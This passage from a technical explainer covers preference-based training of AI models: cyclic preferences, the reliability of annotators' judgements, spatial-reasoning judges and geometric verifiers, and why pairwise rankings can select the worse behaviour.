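Suppose a client compares three designs for a living room and has a firm order on each of three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | A | B | C |
| Cost | B | C | A |
| Light | C | A | B |

From each pair, the client picks the design that wins on two of the three criteria. A beats B on comfort and light, B beats C on comfort and cost, and C beats A on cost and light. The verdicts form a cycle, although the client makes no mistakes and applies the same rule every time.

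Fixed weights would remove the cycle, because each design would have one total, and totals can always be ranked, perhaps with ties. If first place on a criterion earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and comfort counts for 50%, cost for 30% and light for 20%, the totals are 1.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.7 for C. If comfort and cost swap weights, B leads with 1.3, followed by C with 0.9 and A with 0.8. Equal weights give a three-way tie. As with the butterfly poems, the order depends on the rule for combining the criteria.

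If the training data contain all three comparisons, the designs come out tied. But developers often collect only some of the pairs. If they collect only A against B and B against C, the data look like a consistent order with A at the top, and training will favour A even though the client prefers C to A. Asking the client to rank all three designs also hides the cycle, since any ranking has to put one of them first.

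The same thing happens if three people each care about one criterion and vote. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. They also show that if at least three people draw their rankings at random, with every ranking possible, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

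Cycles are much rarer in small groups of answers. If three people each pick one of the six possible orders of three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. Real people also agree on many comparisons, such as that a proper answer is better than gibberish. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that one reward model can capture a divided crowd's view of every possible answer, but it matters less for the four or eight answers in a typical training group.

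### Answers without a preference behind them

The client at least had firm views on comfort, cost and light. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the annotators who supply the verdicts always have a preference to report.

Their argument starts from three conditions that a comparison must meet to measure a preference. The quality being compared must be defined well enough that annotators understand it in the same way. The annotator must have a stable attitude towards it, and the question must capture that attitude without distorting it.

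Tasks with clear quality differences, such as judging a robot's backflip, plausibly meet these conditions, but many value-laden judgements don't. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. An annotator may never have thought about whether a chatbot should comment on a celebrity's character. The wording of the question can also sway the answer, as when people choose differently if told of a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether the responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them.

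Much of the support for the idea that annotators may lack settled preferences comes from older research on surveys. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same policy question, asked months apart, were almost uncorrelated. Respondents seemed to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Some annotators probably do the same, but the survey research can't show how many.

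Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. The examples in the table are scores that one annotator gave to the same chatbot reply on different occasions.

| Kind of response | What happens | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no view but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" gets 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
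| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model gets 87 and 54 | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task, or understands a criterion differently from other people | A reply that only repeats the user's words gets 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen the annotators |
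| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement gets 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Repeating a question can't reveal every measurement artefact. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, and the developer may mistake this reading of the word for a difference in values.

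Constructed preferences can also produce cycles. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the political scientist John Zaller, who argued that people hold many considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If the client thinks of one criterion at random before each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The client answers honestly each time, and each pair seems to have a favourite, but the three options have no overall order.

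### Repeated and reworded questions

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often annotators contradict themselves in PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which people rated chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored replies to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. Most of these were not true repeats, because only 65 pairs also had identical replies, and both replies came from the same chatbot in only 44 of those.

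They sorted the 44 cases by hand and counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artefacts and 1 genuine preference. They acknowledge that these counts can't show how common such responses are, because they picked the cases for their differing scores. The sample is also a weak test of their claim about values, since only four cases were value-laden, while eighteen were generic exchanges such as greetings and eight were factual. They also classified cases partly by type of content, so it is unsurprising that all the greetings were classed as non-attitudes.

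Also, these were scores, not comparisons. Someone who gives a greeting 10 on one day and 100 on another may simply not know how to use the scale. If asked to choose between the greeting and an insult, they would probably pick the greeting every time.

Their other dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written eleven versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Li and colleagues chose the 150 prompts from these versions, mostly from the middle of the range, where they expected people to disagree.

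Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. They found three such pairs, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

A single researcher decided which prompts counted as equivalent, and the reactor prompts may not have been equivalent. Annotators rated one of them 15 points more harmful on average, perhaps because it explicitly mentioned ignoring alarms. The pair about reverse-engineering software is better evidence. Its average ratings differed by only 1 point, yet 22.2% of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart, so the differences must have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out.

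Annotators were more consistent when the prompts differed in substance. In four other pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to seem more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic cruelty. Only 7.9% of the paired ratings contradicted the expected order by more than 15 points.

*PluriHarms* and PRISM contain ratings, so they only indirectly show whether people's rankings are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests this more directly. Its participants chose which of two answers they would rather receive to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

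They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than reversals. The sample was only ten people, but they were unusually well placed to judge, because the answers were meant for them and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially.

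### Scores and comparisons that disagree

People's preferences can also depend on whether they score answers or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of individual answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, comparisons of the same answers in pairs. For 500 pairs judged by people, the ratings and comparisons disagreed 59% of the time.

Most of that disagreement came from the 45% of pairs in which one method produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of those where both picked a winner. Some of these reversals may reflect differences between people, because the ratings and comparisons may have come from different annotators. But that can't explain the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which supplied both ratings and comparisons for 42,000 pairs and picked opposite winners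 in 8.9% of them.

Annotators' explanations suggest that the format changes which qualities they notice. In one example, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but people scoring the answers separately marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The format used in testing also affects which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo supplying both kinds of feedback, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. When they scored each answer separately, the gains were similar, at 4.3 and 5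 points. Some of the advantage of training on comparisons may therefore appear only when the test also uses comparisons.

### Noise or a minority view

If some responses have no preference behind them, a developer might want to remove the least consistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues explored this with the *PluriHarms* ratings. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or physical harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

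$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of that annotator's ratings}}$$

They take a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign that the annotator's ratings are no more structured than random ones.

Annotators below the median ratio rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Removing the less consistent half, those above the median, would raise the average harm rating by about half that difference, or 6.6 points.

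Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure seems to add the two counts.

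Even 11.3% would matter for a safety system, so it is important to know whether the filter removes noise or a minority view. The ratio is a poor way to tell. If each theme contains both mild and severe requests, an annotator who ignores severity, giving every request about weapons a 90 and every request about gossip a 10, gets a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another who gives severe requests a 90 and mild ones a 10, whatever the topic, gets a ratio of about 1, which counts as random. This is a concern with *PluriHarms* because Li and colleagues deliberately varied the severity of the prompts.

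The 13-point gap might mean that the less consistent annotators are more permissive, but random answering could also produce it. People who answer at random will average about 50, so they will look permissive if careful annotators average more than that.

Li and colleagues found some evidence for real differences of view. Annotators with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Pure noise would not correlate with people's backgrounds. However, personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

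Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so their filter probably doesn't single out one demographic group. It could still remove people from many backgrounds who share a permissive outlook. Giving the same people the same prompts again would help to distinguish a minority view from noise, since only the minority view should persist.

### Training on unsettled preferences

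A developer with enough comparisons can learn from a preference that isn't stable. Suppose someone picks A over B three times out of four. If the choices are independent, the majority of five choices will favour A 90% of the time, and a Bradley-Terry model will assign A a reward 1.1 higher than B's.

The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is compatible with this. Ignoring ties, if people chose their favourite 80% of the time, their two choices would match in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. But the rate would also be 68% if people had a fixed favourite in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest, because $0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68$. Nearly two-thirds of the comparisons would then contain no preference to learn.

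More data averages out random errors but not errors that all lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point in reply to the suggestion that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem. If annotators react to a particular word, a model trained on more of their data will learn to react to it too. More data doesn't remove a cycle either. In the example where the client thinks of one criterion at random, one option in every pair is favoured two to one, and further comparisons would only confirm the cycle.

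Another reply is that people can differ from each other in consistent ways. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who each judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. Given one judgement and its explanation, a classifier identified the annotator 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Given an average over 50 such pairs, it was right 96.4% of the time.

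A developer could train a separate model for each of these annotators, as Chen and colleagues did. However, their result reflects writing style as well as judgement. Some annotators wrote longer explanations or used more words like "might", and style alone identified the annotator 50.2% of the time. A person can have a recognisable style and still give a different verdict when asked again. The study was also about the meaning of sentences, so it can't show whether people's preferences between chatbot answers are equally stable. And a developer who wants one model for everyone still has to decide whose ranking to follow.

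Separating people doesn't help when one person's own verdicts form a cycle. For such cases, researchers at Google DeepMind developed the method described in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Instead of giving every answer a reward, it estimates the probability that the judge would prefer one answer to another. It then looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. In the notation of *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), the goal is

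$$\pi^\star = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that the judge prefers an answer from policy $\pi$ to one from its rival $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory is a situation where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

In the example of the three rooms, a policy that always proposes A loses to one that always proposes C, but no policy can beat one that proposes each design a third of the time. Against a rival that always proposes A, the mixed policy wins when it proposes C, loses when it proposes B and ties when it proposes A, so it scores 50%. The same holds against B, C or any mixture of them. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea beyond text, to image generators.

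Liu and colleagues show when the method produces a mixture, assuming that the penalty for drifting from the original model is negligible. If no answer beats every other by a majority, and there are no ties, the solution uses at least three different answers. If one answer beats all the others, the solution always gives that one. Liu and colleagues see the mixture as a way to preserve minority preferences, but there is no mixture when one answer beats all the others. If 51% of people prefer A to every other design, the policy always proposes A, however strongly the other 49% dislike it.

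A judge with a settled order of answers can still produce a cycle between models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three models that each pick a number at random. The first picks from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The judge always prefers the higher number. Yet the first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

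Nash learning gives training a well-defined goal when preferences are cyclic, but it doesn't produce a ranking when the judge has none. A client who asks for the best of the three rooms will get one at random. If the verdicts it learns from change with the wording of the question, the policy it produces may change too.

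## Spatial and scene reasoning

Model judges often do badly on questions about space, such as how far apart two chairs are or whether a picture shows the lamp behind the sofa. The answers may have no settled order, as seems true of some value judgements, or they may have one that the judge can't detect. Which explanation applies depends on the kind of spatial task.

### Three kinds of spatial task

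Some questions have a geometric answer. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph in which the centres of a fireplace and a television stand are 1.6 metres apart horizontally. Four models estimated this distance at 1.5, 1.08, 0.75 and 2.85 metres, with errors of 0.10, 0.52, 0.85 and 1.25 metres. These errors put the answers in a strict order that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Comparisons of true distances can't form a cycle, although a model's judgments of which distance is greater can.

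A judge who has only the photograph must estimate the distance before ranking the answers. If the estimate is 1 metre, the judge will rank the answer of 1.08 metres first and the best answer, 1.5 metres, third.

In other tasks, a model must generate a scene that satisfies stated relations, for example a cat to the left of a vase with a lamp behind both. An image that satisfies every relation is better than one that breaks some. Two images that each break a different relation have no obvious order, so the judge should be free to call them a tie.

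The remaining kind is an open judgement of a layout, such as which of two furniture arrangements makes a room more inviting. Only this kind is strictly holistic, because no measurement can determine the answer.

For geometric answers and stated relations, then, a correct order usually exists, and the doubtful condition is whether the judge can see it.

### What people notice when they rank scenes

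*BVB* (Tang, Shimada and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about human judges. Its benchmark covers 288 scenes. For each one, an AI agent watches a video filmed by someone moving through real rooms, then rebuilds it as an animated scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, using only simple shapes such as cubes and cylinders.

Two automatic measures compare each reconstruction with the original. The first is visual similarity, calculated by a video-analysing network called V-JEPA. The second is the share of facts that survive. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, answers questions about the original video, such as how many chairs the room contains or which object appears first, and then answers the same questions from the reconstruction. The score is the share of its correct answers about the original that it also gets right from the reconstruction. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 88.6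 out of 100 for visual similarity but kept only 53.7% of the facts.

Fifteen people also ranked reconstructions from five models. Each person saw nine scenes from a pool of 24. For each scene, they watched the original beside the five reconstructions, without knowing which model had made each one. Their instructions were to consider the objects' identity, the spatial layout, the camera's path and the order in which objects appeared.

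The rankings tracked visual similarity much more closely than retained facts, although these criteria are largely factual. Across 120 combinations of scene and model, the raters' preferences had a rank correlation of 0.83 with visual similarity, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Their correlation with retained facts was 0.11 across the 110 combinations that had that score.

The researchers attribute the gap to the format. Ranking five videos side by side is a visual comparison, so people give weight to overall appearance even when the criteria are factual. They also warn that the combinations come from only 24 scenes and five models and are not independent, so the correlations describe only this sample.

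The low figure also has a statistical explanation. GPT-5.4-mini answered 1,827 questions correctly on the originals, or about six per scene. If a model keeps half the facts on average, chance alone will typically move its score on a single scene by about 20 points. The five models' averages are within 9 points of one another, so this noise could hide much of any link between facts and preferences. Averages over all 288 scenes are much less noisy, and they show a quite different pattern.

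| Model | Raters' mean rank | Visual similarity | Facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.47 | 85.4 | 51.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.23 | 79.0 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.03 | 74.5 | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.70 | 74.5 | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.58 | 63.5 | 43.0% |

Ranking the five models by retained facts gives the same order as the raters' rankings, except that Grok and Gemini swap places. Five models are too few to prove much, but this agreement is a reason not to conclude from the 0.11 that people ignore facts. There is stronger evidence that appearance dominates their rankings. A developer who trained an agent on such rankings would mainly teach it to make scenes look right, and the agent might be penalized only slightly for miscounting chairs.

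### What model judges can see

Given 16 frames from each original video, GPT-5.4-mini answered only 35.6% of the 5,130 questions correctly. When it used the reconstructions instead, it correctly answered 22.6% of the multiple-choice questions it had got wrong from the originals, below the 27.9% expected from guessing. It apparently kept making the same mistakes, so a majority vote over repeated answers would not remove them.

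Other small models have trouble too. *Spatial-Zero* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on six spatial benchmarks. It averaged 50.1%, with scores ranging from 31.7% on questions that require combining several images to 77.0% on an easier set about everyday scenes.

Reasoning in writing before answering may not make a judge better at spatial questions. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested seventeen models on thirteen spatial benchmarks in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average across several families of open models. Eight of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning about images, and seven of these did worse than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B did when it answered directly.

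The effect was smaller and less consistent in OpenAI's models. Reasoning raised the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini by half a point or less, and lowered those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano by 0.65 and 1.23 points. OpenAI's models wrote much shorter reasoning, and Kancheti and colleagues think this may be why the effect was smaller. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

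A further test suggests why reasoning can hurt. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey rectangle and added the option "cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76% of the time when it answered directly but only 43% when it reasoned first. The eight specially trained models chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. One of them, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, described a cave entrance below the trees and gave its coordinates.

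A judge with this habit would reward whatever sounds likely from the text. But these tests measured question answering, and comparing two images may be easier. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, tested comparison directly with 365 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image follows the spatial relations in a prompt and the other breaks one to three of them. The table gives the share of pairs that each judge ordered correctly.

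| Judge | One relation broken | Two or three broken | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |

PickScore and HPSv3 are reward models trained on people's preferences between images. PickScore did no better than guessing, so a reward model can learn what people like overall and still fail to detect spatial relations. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always detected them, so a model judge could already do this in 2025, at least for pairs like these.

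The pairs were favourable to a careful judge because the same image generator made both images in each pair, which limits differences in style, and because people checked the pairs. Training will also include pairs in which both images get a relation wrong, or in which the wrong image is much prettier.

We can only infer how much harder spatial answers are to rank than essays, because separate studies tested the two kinds of task with different models, judges and data.

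### Ranking with help from geometry

If the judge is the weak point, preference training should work once the judge has access to the geometry. Three projects tried giving it that access in different ways.

Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Preference Rewarding for MLLMs Spatial Understanding*, worked with models that describe part of a photograph and give the coordinates of a box around each object they mention. They used 10,000 photographs in which the objects' positions were already marked. A model wrote several descriptions of the same region, and a formula scored each one. CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, supplied 80% of the score, and the overlap between the model's boxes and the marked ones supplied the other 20%.

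The best and worst descriptions formed a pair for DPO. Before training, Qiu and colleagues replaced the boxes in the best description with the matching ground-truth boxes, which made it more accurate than anything the model had written.

The training mostly made roughly correct boxes more precise. Accuracy was based on the overlap between predicted and true boxes, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. When an overlap of 0.5 counted as correct, the accuracy of the model Ferret-7B rose only from 83.9% to 84.9%. When the test required 0.9, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 52.2%.

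Part of the gain did not require ranking. Training the model to imitate the winners, without showing it any losers, raised accuracy at the looser standard from 83.91% to 84.35%, compared with 84.93% for DPO. Ranking descriptions by their boxes alone gave 84.25%, slightly less than the 84.45% from ranking them by text alone. Much of the geometric information may have come from the corrected boxes, since accuracy was 84.41% without them. Some of these small differences could be due to chance.

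Shen, Liu and colleagues ranked written explanations for their model, SpatialReasoner-R1. Several models proposed reasoning steps, and a search procedure kept the promising ones. Model judges then checked whether the description matched the image, whether the spatial claims matched the image and a depth map (which records how far away the point at each pixel is), and whether the reasoning was coherent.

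In one example, the question is about the height of a kitchen island. The better answer adds a 20 cm gap to the height of a 75 cm stool to get 95 cm. The worse answer halves a height of 90 cm without a good reason and wrongly puts the island lower than the counter behind it.

They also changed DPO. Their version splits each answer into a description and the reasoning that follows, and gives each part its own value of $\beta$, the setting that controls the strength of the training signal:

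$$\beta_s = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w_s - 1)], \qquad w_{\text{reason}} = \sigma\big(\lambda(\Delta_{\text{reason}} - \Delta_{\text{desc}})\big)$$

$s$ stands for one of the two parts, and $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's on that part. The two weights $w$ add up to one. The best settings were $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.6$. With these settings, if the winner leads by 2 points more on reasoning than on description, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.77. Its $\beta$ rises by 16%, and the description's $\beta$ falls by 16%. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version therefore partly uses how much better the winner was.

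The gains were large on SpatialRGPT-Bench, a test with known answers. Some of its questions are about relations between objects, such as which is taller, and others are about distances, sizes or directions.

| Training of the larger (8B) model | Relations | Distances, sizes and directions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | 79.7% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 91.4% | 68.2% |
| DPO with separate parts | 95.5% | 77.3% |

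The strongest earlier model, SpatialRGPT-8B, scored 92.7% and 61.4%. The benchmark has its own answer key, so the improvement was measured independently of the judges that built the training pairs. This makes it better evidence than most of the essay experiments could provide.

Tang, Feng and colleagues used a simpler source of reliable pairs for their image reward model, SpatialScore. GPT-5 wrote a prompt that described several spatial relations, then a second version with one or more of them changed, for instance by moving an object from left to right. The same image generator drew both versions. The image from the original prompt counted as the winner, so nobody had to give an overall opinion of the two images. People then removed pairs in which the winning image didn't follow its prompt.

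They made more than 80,000 such pairs and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. Its accuracy on the 365 test pairs rose from 60.2% to 95.8%, about three more pairs than Gemini 2.5 Pro got right. A small model can therefore learn to recognize these relations. But the test pairs were made in much the same way as the training pairs, so the model may do worse on mistakes that a generator makes without being prompted to.

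The reward model then supplied the scores for training an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, with GRPO. The generator produced 24 images for each prompt, and only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones were used in the update. Its average score from the reward model rose from 2.18 to 7.81, but this shows only that it improved on the measure it was trained to raise. It also improved on other benchmarks. Its score for spatial relations on DPG-Bench rose from 87.1 to 93.2, and its score for three-dimensional layouts on UniGenBench++ rose from 66.7 to 77.3 with short prompts and from 74.2 to 80.1 with long ones.

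Tang, Feng and colleagues compared this with an earlier version of the same generator that another team had trained with a rule-based checker, which detects objects in the image and works out whether they are in the right places. Training with the checker raised scores on short prompts about basic relations from 76.9 to 85.1, but with long prompts the score for two-dimensional layouts fell from 81.9 to 44.5. Training with SpatialScore instead raised that long-prompt score to 89.1.

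The checker handles only simple prompts that place one object beside another, and it often fails when one object partly hides another. The narrow prompts may have hurt training more than the checker's errors did, because the generator was not trained on anything longer. Either way, a rule that can verify a few relations may train a generator less well than a learned ranking that covers the full range of prompts.

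### Computing the answers

A program with full access to a scene's geometry can mark answers right or wrong, so training no longer needs a judge. *SpatialEvo* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 3D scans of real rooms. Each scan provides a point cloud, which is a large set of measured positions on the room's surfaces, and the camera's position and direction for each image.

One model alternates between generating questions about the images and answering them. A small language model identifies the objects and images each question refers to. A program then checks that the objects exist and that the question has a clear answer, and penalises the model for generating a question that fails either check. If the question is valid, the program computes the answer. For example, to decide which of two objects is nearer, it projects the scanned points onto the photograph and compares the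 objects' median depths. The rewards for GRPO are based on these computed answers.

*SpatialEvo* covers sixteen types of question and reports the highest average score over nine benchmarks among the methods it compared, for models of two sizes. It calls its rewards "zero-noise", which is fair for the arithmetic, but the language model can still misread a question, and the program has to use one definition of each term. The program measures the distance between two objects from their nearest points, whereas the question about the fireplace asked for the distance between centres. A model that measures between centres will get no credit for a sensible answer.

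*Spatial-Zero* generates rooms instead of using scans. One model proposes a scene and some multiple-choice questions about it, a second writes a Blender program that builds the scene, and a third learns to answer the questions from the rendered images. The program sets the position of every object, so it can also compute the answers. When people checked 200 questions, they found 196 answerable from the images and agreed with the computed answer on 195 of those. After three rounds of training, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 47.8% to 50.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 50.1% to 53.4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

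The method also works on the supply of informative pairs. If the answering model gets a question right with probability $p$, the model that proposed the question receives a difficulty reward of

$$4p(1-p)$$

The reward is highest when the answering model is right half the time. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that two independent attempts contain one right and one wrong answer is $2p(1-p)$, so the reward favours questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. One question asked which object was resting on top of a television. In the first round, the model got it right in 7 of 8 attempts, so 7 of the 28 possible pairs of attempts were informative, meaning they contained one right and one wrong answer. As the proposing model put more distracting objects near the television, the model's correct attempts fell to 6, giving 12 informative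 pairs, and then to 4, giving 16.

Replacing the computed labels with a model's own answers eliminated the entire gain from training. The model's labels matched the geometry 86.7% of the time, yet the final average was 47.56%, slightly below the untrained model's 47.78%. In Yu's lunar-lander experiments, by contrast, wrong verdicts on a quarter of pairs did little harm when the pairs were nearly tied. The errors here probably did more harm because a model tends to repeat its spatial mistakes, so its own labels confirm them.

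*Spatial-Zero* also cites a more extreme result from *SpatialEvo*. The score on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms, fell from 46.1 to 18.8 when the majority vote of the model's own answers replaced the computed answers. Agreement among a model's answers is therefore a poor substitute for checking them against the geometry.

Computing answers requires a scan or a scene built by a program. A developer with only ordinary photographs may still be able to get object boxes or a depth map for them, as Qiu and colleagues and Shen, Liu and colleagues did. The gains they reported can't be compared directly with those of *SpatialEvo* and *Spatial-Zero*, because the starting models and benchmarks differ.

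### Ranking the answers that pass

A computed answer can't be used to judge whether the reasoning behind a correct response is good. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) makes this point about training on images in general, and its method adds a second reward for the reasoning.

Spatial questions are especially prone to this problem. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, and guesses based on how the world usually looks do better. The model that described a cave in a grey rectangle might well have answered correctly about a real photograph, since caves are often lower than the trees around them. A verifier would then have rewarded an invented description.

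One solution is to have a judge rank only the answers that the verifier has passed and leave all the wrong ones at the bottom. The judge's mistakes can then never put a wrong answer above a right one. But the ranking can have more influence than the developer intends. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the judge adds a bonus of up to 0.2, depending on the answer's rank among the right ones. GRPO turns the rewards for four answers into these advantages:

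| Group of four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | 1.2, 1, 0, 0 | 1.17, 0.81, −0.99, −0.99 |
| All right | 1.2, 1.13, 1.07, 1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

In the mixed group, the judge makes only a small difference compared with the verifier. When every answer is right, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the judge's small bonus to full size, and training makes two of the right answers less likely. The judge therefore has the most influence on prompts that the policy has already learned to solve. Niu and colleagues' limit on the penalty for correct answers would reduce that influence.

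The judge of the reasoning also needs information about the scene's geometry, or it will prefer fluent reasoning that describes the scene incorrectly. One way to use this information is to check each spatial claim against a depth map, as the judges for SpatialReasoner-R1 did.

The same division of labour could help with open judgements of a layout. A program can check whether the sofa fits and the door still opens, and people can then rank the arrangements that pass. Their preferences may still be unsettled, as with the client's three rooms, but the program will already have rejected any attractive layout that blocks the door.

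## Why correct rankings can still select the wrong behaviour

Training on rankings can pick the worse behaviour even when the judge has a settled order of preference, sees every relevant difference and ranks answers that really do differ, because rankings leave out how much each difference matters. This does no harm if the model can give its best answer to every query separately. But if the model has to apply one habit to many queries, a gain on one query may come with a loss on another, and we can't tell which habit is better without knowing the size of each.

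### Ten queries and two strategies

Suppose a model receives ten equally common queries that it can't tell apart, so it must treat them all the same way. Strategy A gives perfect answers to nine of them and fails completely on the tenth. Strategy B gives slightly weaker answers to all ten.

| Strategy | Score on each of nine queries | Score on the tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
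| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| A, if its tenth answer is nearly right | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Behaviour B is better overall than behaviour A but loses nine out of ten comparisons with it. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward about 2.2 higher than B's, and a policy trained on that reward learns to use A.

Now suppose A's tenth answer scores 0.9 instead of 0. A is now the better strategy, but the rankings don't change, because A still wins the same nine comparisons and loses the same one. Even with more comparisons or a more careful judge, a method that uses only rankings gets the same data in both cases, so it must make the same choice in both. Choosing A is wrong in the first case, and choosing B is wrong in the second.

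Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this with two prompts. One model is better on the first prompt and the other on the second. Two developers could give the same rankings on both prompts but want different models, because they care about different prompts. The problem arises for each developer alone, so it doesn't depend on disagreement between judges.

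Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in practice by tracking 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Some of these increases may have other causes, such as mistaken labels, but the result suggests that training often improves some answers at the expense of others.

### Queries as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) estimates how much the missing information can hurt a model's performance. The paper assumes that a language model acquires a fixed set of abilities during its initial training on large amounts of text, and that later training, or post-training, changes only which ability the model uses for which query. The model sorts each query into one of a limited number of internal categories and then chooses an ability for each category,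 possibly at random. The ten-query example has one category and two abilities.

They compare this to an election in which the queries are the voters and the abilities are the candidates. Each query ranks the abilities by how well they answer it. The categories are like electoral districts, each with its own winner. Unlike an ordinary election, training can also redraw the districts.

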